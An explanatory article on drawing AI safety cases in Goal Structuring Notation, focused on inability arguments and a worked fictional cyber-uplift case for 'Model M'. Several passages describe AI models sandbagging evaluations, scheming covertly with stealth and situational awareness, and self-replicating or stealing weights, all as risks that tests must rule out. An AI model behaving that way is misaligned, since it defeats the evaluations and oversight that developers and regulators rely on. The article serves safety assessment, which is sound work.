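# Goal Structuring Notation for arguments that a frontier AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

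## What are safety cases, Goal Structuring Notation and inability arguments?

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a method of drawing an argument as a diagram. Boxes hold the claims, other shapes hold the reasoning, background and evidence, and arrows connect them. Safety engineers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and industry now uses it to argue that aircraft, trains and medical devices are safe enough to operate. In 2024 researchers began to propose it for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, too. One argument they wanted to diagram was the inability argument, which claims that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whoever uses it and whatever they try.

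### Safety cases

GSN exists mainly to present safety cases. In a safety case, a developer or operator argues step by step, and with evidence for each step, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. When the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) began work on safety cases for AI, it took its definition of the term from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56.

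*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and what safeguards are in place. The argument is the hierarchy of claims leading up to the objective, and the evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results, expert consultations and reports from outside testers. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Showing that it followed every recommended testing procedure is not enough, because the claim at the top of a safety case is about an outcome.

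*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore oil industry followed after Piper Alpha. Regulations of 1992 put into force some of the main recommendations of the public inquiry into that disaster, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Defence followed in 1996, with the second issue of Standard 00-56.

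Before safety cases, regulators wrote detailed technical requirements, and a company showed that its plant was safe by meeting them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes how responsibility then moved to developers and operators, who had to construct the argument for safety themselves. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) criticises the older approach because companies could comply without properly understanding their risks, and because fixed rules could hold back industries whose technology kept changing. The second criticism explains much of the appeal of safety cases for AI, where any list of required design features would soon be out of date.

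### How GSN came about

The theory behind the notation comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s proposed a general structure for practical arguments with six elements. In an AI safety case, the claim might be that a certain model cannot help a novice break into a power company's network. The data are that the model failed a set of hacking exercises. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is that a model able to help with the break-in would have managed at least some of the exercises. The backing supports the warrant and could be a study of how real break-ins proceed. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail despite this support, such as the testers having given the model poor instructions. The qualifier is a phrase such as "very probably" that states how confident the author is in the claim.

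York's first attempt, A Safety Argument Manager (ASAM), applied Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases. The University of York's *COM04 The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study the university submitted to a national research assessment, reports that this did not suit users because they needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction, from the safety of a whole aircraft down to one component. Toulmin's scheme describes a single step of an argument well but is less help in arranging hundreds of steps into levels. For that, the researchers borrowed from goal-based requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering in which designers break a broad goal for a system into narrower ones until each is small enough to build. GSN, which came out of the follow-on project ASAM-II, combines Toulmin's scheme with this method of breaking down goals.

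Early users such as Rolls-Royce found GSN promising but drew their diagrams inconsistently because the symbols had no fixed meanings. Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis gave the symbols clear meanings and set out a step-by-step method for building an argument. From 2007 to 2011, a group of users from industry and universities worked out a common definition, published in November 2011 as Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). Version 2, published in January 2018, made clarifications and small corrections. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) made larger changes in the current version, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). It developed the notation for splitting an argument into modules, and added notation for recording why a reader should have confidence in a given step and for showing objections in the diagram. SCSC also warns that putting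 an argument into GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

GSN was widely used by 2013. York's case study reports that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, a figure it takes from Adelard, a firm that sells software for writing safety cases. York was promoting its own research in the case study, so the figure deserves some caution, but Hawkins also calls GSN the most commonly used notation of its kind.

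Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls Toulmin's continuing influence unfortunate. Classical logic lets us check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing anything about the subject. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and his scheme doesn't separate checking the reasoning from judging their truth. Rushby thinks safety engineers should keep the two separate as far as they can. His advice is sound for arguments about AI, but it isn't enough, because the warrant in the hacking example is a disputed claim about the world, which logic alone can't settle.

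The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), developed by Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that readers can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach taken to support the claim, and evidence as a reference to a document such as a reliability report. The argument can be omitted if the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it. Rushby finds the two notations similar, though they use different shapes and their arrows point in opposite directions. People using CAE also tend to write more about why each step is justified, while those using GSN rely more on the diagram's structure. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a detailed published inability argument about cyberattacks, uses CAE.

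### Frontier models and how developers test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones available. This standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model of 2024 is not one today. A dangerous capability is one that would let the model, or a person using it, do severe harm, for instance by guiding someone through making a biological weapon.

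Developers use company-wide policies called safety frameworks to set out how they will handle such abilities. A framework typically names the dangerous capabilities and sets a capability threshold for each, a level above which the company must add protections. A capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in October 2024, four companies had published a framework and sixteen had promised to. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must both show that a model is under the threshold and explain why models under the threshold are safe enough.

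Testing for the dangerous thing itself is often out of the question, since no one should find out whether a model can help make a weapon by having it help make one. Evaluators use proxy tasks instead. A proxy task is a safe test chosen so that a model which fails it would also fail at the dangerous activity. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give these illustrations:

| Unacceptable outcome | Route to it | Proxy task |
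|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon with the model's help | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development |
| AI systems acquire destructive power on their own | They survive and copy themselves on the internet at a profit, and build up money | Set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, using a browser |
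| AI systems steal the weights of a more powerful misaligned model | They break into the laboratory's servers over the network | Find weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information |

(A model's weights are the numbers that training produces; whoever has them can run the model.)

A low score on a proxy task can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation. Testers vary the model's instructions and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools or work through a problem in stages. They also fine-tune the model by training it further on the task, often with examples of people doing it well. Fine-tuning is also meant to counter sandbagging, since a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately underperform on a test.

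### The six claims of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard form of the argument in March 2024. The conclusion is that the AI systems could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Six claims support it:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the part of the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI systems themselves could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the systems.
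2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that systems unable to do them are also unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The systems fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have at those tasks.
5. The systems will go on failing for as long as the deployment lasts, even as they learn or people modify them.
6. The red team is competitive with real users, and with the AI systems, at finding harmful strategies.

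Claim 2 is that if the model can carry out the dangerous strategy, it can also do the proxy task. Claims 3 and 4 together establish that it can't do the proxy task, so it can't carry out the dangerous strategy. Claim 5 extends this conclusion over time, and claims 1 and 6 are meant to ensure that no important strategy was left out.

Claim 2 requires the proxy task to be no harder than the dangerous activity. If the proxy is much easier, it can at worst cause a false alarm, because a model can do well on the bioweapon questions and still be of little use to a terrorist. A proxy that is harder in some irrelevant way is dangerous because it can miss a real ability. For example, a model that could not get through Mechanical Turk's sign-up pages would fail the test even if it could earn money through some other service.

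For claim 3, a developer need only demonstrate a dangerous capability on an array of proxy tasks to show that a model has it, but must defend the whole list of tasks to show that the model lacks it. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, as the best method for showing this lack. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, so its failure is weaker evidence, because a model that never tries the right approach produces nothing to reward.

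Clymer and colleagues are least comfortable with Claim 4. They list several ways fine-tuning could fail to reveal an ability the model has. The model might be able to do the task using a different method from the one in the demonstrations, the training run might go wrong, or the examples might be too few or too similar. A very advanced model might also resist the training. They write that the assumptions behind the method are not well understood and need further research.

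Claim 5 is a forecast. The developer can keep testing the model after release, but this helps only while the weights are secure, because stolen copies cannot be recalled. Otherwise the developer must allow for improvement in advance. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding and for a substantial amount of additional training, and it requires a new safety case once improvement has used up the buffer. The acceptable level of risk also depends on the period a case covers. Clymer and colleagues, writing in the same year, mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment. For a one-year deployment, that is ten thousand times the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, though both numbers are only illustrations.

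No red team will think of everything, so claim 6 is only that the red team can keep up with its opponents. To argue this, the developer has to say who those opponents are, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Scaffolding is the hardest part, because outsiders will keep improving it after testing ends. Clymer and colleagues propose establishing a margin of safety by also testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails those too, a modest improvement is unlikely to make it capable of the dangerous task itself. Their example of a model with a comfortable margin is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could do very little.

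### Control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer and colleagues describe four categories of safety argument (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference) using the analogy of a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber cannot steal the diamond because he is an infant who cannot yet walk. In a control argument, he could steal it if he were free, but he is in jail. For an AI model, the jail is monitoring and restricted access. In a trustworthiness argument, he could steal it but would not, because he is firmly law-abiding. In a deference argument, the owner takes the word of a credible security manager that the diamond is safe. In the AI case, the manager is another AI system.

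Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move along this sequence as models improved. They rated inability arguments based on capability evaluations as potentially strong evidence but weak on scalability, meaning they would stop working for very capable systems. They thought a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities in the table above.

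Their descriptions of what AI could not do date from March 2024. Later that year, AISI judged that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough for those risks. The classification of safety arguments has lasted better than those judgements. Feakins and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report takes its definition of a safety case from the 2024 work, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* still sorted safety arguments into inability, control and alignment, and credited the ordering to papers from 2024.

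Feakins and colleagues, who are themselves from York, criticise how the AI researchers have used safety cases. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe, they write, because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the case. The criticism fits the six claims, since none of them concerns how the model was built. The comparison with aircraft is not exact, because AI developers do not specify a model's abilities one by one and often learn of them only by testing, but they do choose its training data. Feakins and colleagues suggest changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological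 and nuclear weapons. A developer who had done so could offer that as a further reason to believe the test results.

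## How do the elements of GSN state that a model lacks a capability?

Everything in a GSN inability argument has to be one of six kinds of element. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each kind a shape, a definition and a grammatical form. The table applies these elements to Model M, an invented language model whose developer wants to show that it is too weak to turn amateurs into capable hackers. The attacker types come from *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which ranks them in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state.

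| Element | Shape | What it holds | Grammar | Statement for Model M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim | A full sentence | G1: Model M cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at attacking critical national infrastructure |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | A short description, often starting "Argument by" or "Argument over" | S1: Argument over the two stages of an attack |
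| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | A noun phrase | Sn1: Discovery suite report, section 4 |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Background that sets the scope of a claim or explains a term | A noun phrase for a reference, a full sentence for an explanation | C1: A technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and four weeks for an attack |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | A full sentence | A1: Technical non-experts have no better data for fine-tuning than the testers had |
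| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim's inclusion or wording, or for the choice of a strategy | A full sentence | J1: A published template for cyber risk uses the same two stages |

A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has some technical training but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. A cybersecurity apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Critical national infrastructure means essential services such as energy, water and health. An attack has two stages. Discovery is finding a vulnerability (a weakness in a computer system), and exploitation is using it to do damage. The identifiers, such as G1 and Sn1, became compulsory in version 3 of the GSN standard, according to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the changes.

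The goals state the whole argument. SCSC compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of working, such as "divide both sides by y". A strategy helps the reader follow the argument, but an author should be able to delete every strategy without breaking the chain of claims. A solution makes no claim. For example, "Discovery suite report, section 4" gives the location of the evidence but not whether Model M did well or badly.

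### How the elements connect

GSN has two kinds of arrow. SupportedBy has a solid head and runs from a claim down to whatever supports it. InContextOf has a hollow head and usually runs sideways, from a goal or strategy to the background it depends on. SCSC permits only these connections:

| Arrow | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| SupportedBy | Goal | Goal, strategy or solution |
| SupportedBy | Strategy | Goal |
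| InContextOf | Goal or strategy | Context, assumption or justification |

A strategy leads to goals and never directly to a solution. If the developer draws a strategy, "Argument by capability testing", with the test report directly beneath it, a reader learns that testing took place and where the report is, but not what the developer concludes from it. The developer has to put a goal in between, such as "Model M scored below every apprentice on the discovery suite". That claim could be false, and a reviewer can check it against the report.

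Some sources don't follow this rule. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation*, a page about its drawing software, describes a solution as evidence for a goal or a strategy. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* includes code for translating GSN into SACM, a common data format for arguments, and the code allows solutions beneath a strategy. Developers' software may therefore not catch the mistake of placing a solution there.

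SCSC also recommends that the goal directly above a solution state exactly what the evidence shows. The subject of such a goal is the evidence, while the goals higher up are about the model. For the discovery stage, the chain might run like this, from top to bottom:

- Goal: Model M cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities.
- Goal: Model M cannot reach apprentice level on the discovery suite.
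- Goal: The report records no run in which Model M matched the lowest-scoring apprentice.
- Solution: Discovery suite report, section 4.

Writing out the chain of goals separates two doubts that a test score alone does not distinguish. The step from the first goal to the second depends on the suite resembling real attacks, and the step from the second to the third depends on elicitation. Each step needs an additional goal alongside it to address its doubt. The solution should point to the relevant section of a report. Where there are several pieces of evidence, SCSC prefers a separate goal for each, but it sees no need for a goal per test when "unit test results" would be enough.

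Several arrows leaving one goal represent a single inference. If G1 rests on one goal about discovery and another about exploitation, the author claims that G1 is true if both are. This can resolve ambiguity in prose. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls its proxy tasks adequate if the model's "failure to perform above the threshold in either task suite" means that there is no cause for concern. The quoted phrase could mean failing both suites or failing at least one. Putting two goals under G1 commits the author to the first reading, which is more cautious because a non-expert who cannot find a new vulnerability can look up a known one and may need help only with exploiting it.

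Core GSN has no arrow for "either of these is enough". One would often be useful in inability arguments, because a plan with several necessary steps fails if any step fails. For example, Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One branch claimed that the model lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that scheming requires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists this either-or form among the argument's departures from the rules of Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). In GSN, the author would have to write the whole either-or claim as one goal and explain below it which half the evidence supports.

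SCSC also forbids loops. A developer would create one by supporting "The discovery suite resembles real attacks" with "Model M's low score on the suite fits its inability to attack real systems". The second claim assumes G1, which the suite was meant to establish. The two sentences might be fifty pages apart in a long written report, but in a diagram the arrow would have to run back up to G1, where a reviewer or a program can spot it.

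### What the lower claims inherit

A context or an assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the entire argument beneath that element, so the developer doesn't have to repeat it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. If the developer uses the same two-stage split in another branch, they must link J1 again or restate it there.

Inherited context can make test results irrelevant to the goal they are meant to support. Suppose a context beside G1 defines Model M as the released product, with a web browser, the ability to run code and a memory of past conversations. Every goal below G1 is then about that product. If the testers ran the discovery suite on the bare model, their results don't support G1, even if they also call the bare model "Model M". SCSC rules out supporting arguments that contradict an inherited context, and it warns about words whose meaning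 changes between levels of the argument, such as "software" meaning one program at the top and another lower down. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* records a doubt of this kind about an inability argument, that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model an ability to act stealthily that it lacked when tested. The paper rates the doubt as high and leaves it unresolved.

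Assumptions have a larger effect. A developer can write "The proxy tasks represent the real activity" as an assumption beside the strategy. Everything below the strategy then holds only if the tasks are representative, and the diagram shows that nobody has supported this claim. Because core GSN allows no arrow out of an assumption, the developer would have to redraw the diagram to add support, such as a study that compares the tasks with real break-ins.

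If the developer writes the same sentence as a goal rather than an assumption, it needs evidence or further goals beneath it, and a reviewer can see if there are none. In SCSC's mapping to the SACM data format, an ordinary goal has the label "asserted" and an assumption has the label "assumed". A program could use these labels to list every assumption in a safety case.

In an inability argument, the claim about proxy tasks should nearly always be a goal rather than an assumption. Without that claim, the developer has shown only that Model M fails the proxy tasks. A reviewer who rejects it has no reason to accept G1, however careful the testing was.

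*Safety case template for frontier AI* argues for this claim by proposing experiments in which people of different skill levels attempt the tasks, along with expert judgement of how well each type of attacker would do. It leaves some other claims as assumptions. One is that conventional and novel attacks together make up all possible attacks, which is true by definition and needs no evidence. Another is that there are only two key reasons why tests might miss an ability: testers who try too little and models that deliberately underperform. This claim is empirical and could be wrong, so it would be better as a goal.

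Adelard suggests using assumptions to mark uncertainty or a question that another party is handling. A1, about the attackers' data, is a reasonable assumption because the developer can't survey what data every amateur hacker has. It is plausible for a data analyst with $1,000 but not for a government, which may have its own secret collection of vulnerabilities to train a model on. If the developer placed A1 at the top of an argument covering every tier of attacker, it would also apply to the branch about states.

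### How to word a claim that a model cannot do something

No number of failed attempts proves that a model is unable to do something, so the word "cannot" in G1 goes beyond any test. What the developer can do is describe in advance a result that would show G1 to be false. This means settling six things:

| Part of the claim | Question to answer | Answer for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model not help with? | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure |
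| Actor | Who is using it? | A technical non-expert |
| Level of help | How much help would refute the claim? | Enough to match a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Attempt budget | How much can the user spend, and how often can they try? | $1,000, four weeks and 100 attempts per target |
| Tools | What can the model use? | A web browser, code execution, public scaffolding and fine-tuning |
| Period | How long does the claim hold? | Six months from release |

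The attempt budget, or the number of tries allowed, is easy to forget and can reverse the conclusion. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 1% chance per attempt will probably fail a test that allows one try, but with 100 tries it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. "Model M failed" is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can easily try again.

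The level of help must also be defined carefully. *Safety case template for frontier AI* counts a model as giving uplift if it raises an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier. This gives testers a definite standard, because they can measure how apprentices perform on the same tasks. However, the definition doesn't cover the number of attacks. If Model M let a data analyst attack a thousand organisations at once, with no more skill than before, G1 would still be true. The template acknowledges that a fuller measure should include the scale and frequency of attacks. A developer worried about scale needs a separate goal for it.

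*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review of a claim that lacked this detail. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim was about the language model alone or also about its scaffolding, memory and tools. The argument applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

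The reviewers also asked for a reasoned limit on how long a claim remains valid and a statement of what behaviour would invalidate it. Their specific concern about scheming was that some of the underlying abilities, such as a model's awareness of its situation, also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to increase abilities that it claims in the safety case are missing. The same is true of Model M, since skill at finding vulnerabilities is valuable to people who defend computer systems.

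Putting all six answers into G1 would also create what SCSC calls an "essay in the box". A goal that contains a whole paragraph usually makes several claims, and a reader cannot tell which of them the evidence below supports. The developer should keep the goal short and put the details in contexts beside it, which every lower goal inherits. A goal should also make only one claim, so the developer should split "Model M cannot help with finding or exploiting vulnerabilities" into two goals. Vague words should be defined in their own contexts. SCSC lists "effective" and "normal" as vague, so "Model M gives no effective help to normal users" would need two definitions before anyone could test it.

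"Model M is safe" is too broad a top goal for an argument that a model lacks a capability. Model M could be useless at hacking and still give dangerous medical advice, so no set of hacking tests could establish that it is safe. A very capable model might also be safe because it has good safeguards, but showing that would require a control argument. SCSC accepts a sentence of this kind at the top of a full safety case, because the argument underneath explains what "safe" means.

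"Model M scored 12%" is too narrow for a top goal. SCSC calls this mistake jumping ahead, which means stating something that supports the objective instead of the objective itself. Its example is a top goal about fitting interlocks to a machine, when the objective is to reduce the risk of injury. A score of 12% might be reassuring or alarming depending on what apprentices score, and the goal doesn't include that comparison. Buhl and colleagues also want the top goal of a safety case to be an outcome, and a score isn't one. Strictly, G1 isn't an outcome either, so in a full safety case it would support a higher goal such as "Model M poses no unacceptable cyber risk".

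An author can also make a negative claim so strong that nothing could support it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports this with the claim that training makes the system refuse forbidden requests. But a system that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and a user who can modify the system may be able to train the refusals away.

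### Unfinished arguments and templates

Developers often want to show the structure of an argument before all the evidence exists. GSN lets them mark a goal or strategy as undeveloped with a hollow diamond at the bottom. Model M's developer might put the diamond under "Fine-tuning brings out whatever ability Model M has at these tasks", the step that Clymer and colleagues were least sure of. Unlike an assumption, an undeveloped goal is one that somebody still has to support. SCSC's mapping labels it "needsSupport".

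Other symbols turn one argument into a pattern that developers can reuse for other models or other risks:

| Symbol | Meaning | Use in an inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Solid ball on an arrow | Repeat this branch; a label gives the number of times | One "cannot help" goal for each risk model |
| Hollow ball on an arrow | Include this branch or leave it out | A branch on deliberate underperformance, which matters less if the case covers only misuse by people |
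| Solid diamond where an arrow divides | Choose *m* of the *n* branches below | Choose one or more of automated tests, tests with a human guiding the model and experiments with human users |
| Small triangle under an element | Replace the placeholder with something specific | "Model M cannot raise a {actor} to the level of a {higher tier} at {activity}" |

Besides a diagram, SCSC asks for a written description of what the pattern is for, when it applies and what work remains after someone has used it. For an inability pattern, the part about remaining work is the most useful, because it can include a warning to developers that filling in the blanks does not show that their proxy tasks are representative.

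Before publishing a finished argument, the author must normally make every choice and fill in every blank. The exception is what SCSC calls a template argument, which version 3 introduced. This is a diagram that needs no further development except for its details, which a table supplies. For Model M, part of the table might look like this:

| {actor} | {higher tier} | {activity} | {suite} |
|---|---|---|---|
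| Technical non-expert | Cybersecurity apprentice | Finding vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure | Discovery suite |
| Technical non-expert | Cybersecurity apprentice | Exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure | Exploitation suite |
| Non-technical novice | Technical non-expert | Sending personalised scam emails | To be decided |

The last cell would be acceptable in a draft but not in a published argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* is closer to a pattern than a template by this definition, because it works through one risk model in detail and includes the others only as illustrations.

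Templates save much drawing, but they can make weak branches look as strong as good ones. The goal "The {suite} resembles real {activity}" has the same wording in every row but needs different evidence in each. For example, a study showing that the discovery suite resembles real attacks does not support this goal for a test about scam emails.

### Errors further down the diagram

A leap of faith is a gap between two claims, or between a claim and its evidence, that the reader cannot fill without further explanation. Model M's developer would make one by drawing an arrow from G1 straight to the discovery suite report. GSN allows an arrow from a goal to a solution, but the reader would have to guess why failing a set of exercises shows that the model cannot help attack a power station. SCSC's remedy is to insert intermediate goals.

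Feakins and colleagues find a similar fault in the published cyber argument. The claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Adding the missing steps would also show that all three concern what the developer would do after a new kind of attack had appeared. They would fit well in a control argument, but they give no reason to think that the model is incapable of such an attack.

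Authors misuse context in two ways. One is to attach the discovery suite report to G1 as a context. The report is evidence that G1 is true, so it belongs in a solution with a goal above it. The other is to put a disputable claim in a context, such as "Testers brought out Model M's full ability". This is worse than calling the claim an assumption, because SCSC translates an explanatory context into SACM as an "axiomatic" claim, which needs no argument. The most doubtful statement in the safety case would then have the same status as the definition of a data analyst.

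A strategy can also hide a claim. For example, "Argument by failure on tasks easier than a real attack" includes the crucial claim that the tasks are easier than a real attack. That claim has no support there, because the goals below the strategy support G1 and not the strategy's wording. The developer should shorten the strategy to "Argument by failure on proxy tasks" and add the goal "No proxy task is harder than the part of a real attack it stands for". A strategy should also describe the reasoning rather than the work, so "Red team tested the model" would become "Argument by appeal to red-team results".

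A well-structured argument can still have too little evidence. If a reviewer notices that the discovery suite contains only weaknesses in websites, the developer can commission more tests or narrow the goal above the report to websites. SCSC requires an author who weakens a claim in this way to work back up the diagram and check every claim that depends on it. Power stations and waterworks also run industrial control systems, which the suite does not test. Unless the developer tests those as well, it must also narrow G1 to websites.

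## What does one complete argument look like, from test results to top claim?

The argument below covers one risk, hacking by amateurs. Model M, its developer, the tests and every result are fictional, and Model M is weak by current standards. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that leading models can now frequently complete apprentice-level cyber tasks. More recently, AISI measured success rates near 100% for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber exercises. Nobody could honestly make this argument for those models, but a developer might still make it for a small one.

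### Building the argument in six steps

SCSC sets out a six-step method for building a goal structure from the top down. The steps are to (1) state a goal, (2) define its terms, (3) choose a strategy for supporting it, (4) explain the basis of that strategy, (5) write the goals the strategy calls for, and (6) attach evidence to any goal basic enough to need no further argument. Each new goal from step 5 goes back to step 1.

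For step 1, the developer writes G1: "Model M cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at attacking software during deployment." The developer narrows the claim from critical national infrastructure to ordinary software, which is all the tests cover.

Steps 2 and 4 produce the background elements:

| Node | Attached to | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | G1 | A technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and four weeks for an attack |
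| C2 | G1 | Apprentice level is the ability to solve tasks that a typical apprentice can solve and a technical non-expert alone cannot |
| C3 | G1 | Attacking software means finding a flaw in it or exploiting one |
| C4 | G1 | The user makes up to 100 attempts at one target, at up to $10 each |
| C5 | G1 | The user has a web browser, code execution, public scaffolding and fine-tuning |
| C6 | G1 | Deployment lasts six months from release |
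| C7 | G1 | "Cannot" means a chance of success of at most 5% for one user and one target |
| J1 | S1 | A published template for cyber risk uses the same two stages |
| A1 | G10 | Technical non-experts have no better data for fine-tuning than the testers had |

C4, the attempt budget, belongs beside G1 so that it applies to every goal below. The developer then can't support any branch with a test that allowed fewer attempts.

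The spending on each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. A user with $1,000 and 100 attempts has $10 for each, so the testers must let Model M use at least $10 of computing per run, because a capable model can fail with less. AISI has a practice network called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A real user might also prefer ten attempts at $100 each. C4 excludes that user from the claim, so a careful developer would test both ways of dividing the money.

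In step 3 the developer chooses an argument over the two stages of an attack (S1). Within each stage, the strategy is an argument by failure on proxy tasks (S2 and S3). The developer has two suites of 60 tasks. In a discovery task, Model M has to locate a flaw in a program. In an exploitation task, it has to use a flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Steps 5 and 6 then give the rest of the argument, which broadly follows the UK cyber template:

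| Goal | Statement | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Model M cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at attacking software during deployment | S1: Argument over the two stages of an attack, leading to G2, G3, G4 and G5 |
| G2 | The listed risk models cover the easiest ways for a technical non-expert to attack software | G12 |
| G3 | Model M as released cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at finding flaws | S2: Argument by failure on proxy tasks, leading to G6, G8 and G9 |
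| G4 | Model M as released cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at exploiting flaws | S3: Argument by failure on proxy tasks, leading to G7, G8 and G9 |
| G5 | Model M will not become able to give such help during deployment | G13 |
| G6 | Model M cannot solve a discovery task | G10, G11, G14 |
| G7 | Model M cannot solve an exploitation task | G10, G11, G15 |
| G8 | No proxy task is harder than the part of a real attack it stands for | G16 |
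| G9 | Help from a technical non-expert does not let Model M solve a proxy task that it fails alone | G17 |
| G10 | Elicitation brought out Model M's full ability at the proxy tasks | G18 |
| G11 | Model M's failures on different tasks have no common cause | G19 |
| G12 | The outside review lists no easier route that the developer missed | Sn3: Risk review, section 2 |
| G13 | The forecast puts six months of expected gains within Model M's margin of safety | Sn4: Capability forecast, section 5 |
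| G14 | The discovery report puts Model M's chance of solving a task in 100 attempts at 4.9% or less | Sn1: Discovery suite report, section 4 |
| G15 | The exploitation report puts Model M's chance of solving a task in 100 attempts at 4.9% or less | Sn2: Exploitation suite report, section 4 |
| G16 | The expert review lists no proxy task as harder than its real counterpart | Sn5: Expert task review, section 3 |
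| G17 | The user study records no task solved by 20 data analysts working with Model M | Sn6: User study report, section 3 |
| G18 | The elicitation log records no further gains in the last three rounds of tuning | Sn7: Elicitation log, section 6 |
| G19 | The run logs record successes on ten easy control tasks with the same setup | Sn8: Run logs, appendix A |

GSN lets a goal support more than one parent, so G8 to G11 appear once but serve both stages.

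### From failed tests to inability

S2 applies the standard inability inference to the discovery stage, in three lines:

1. If Model M could raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at finding flaws, it could solve discovery tasks (G8 and G9).
2. Model M cannot solve discovery tasks (G6).
3. Therefore Model M cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at finding flaws (G3).

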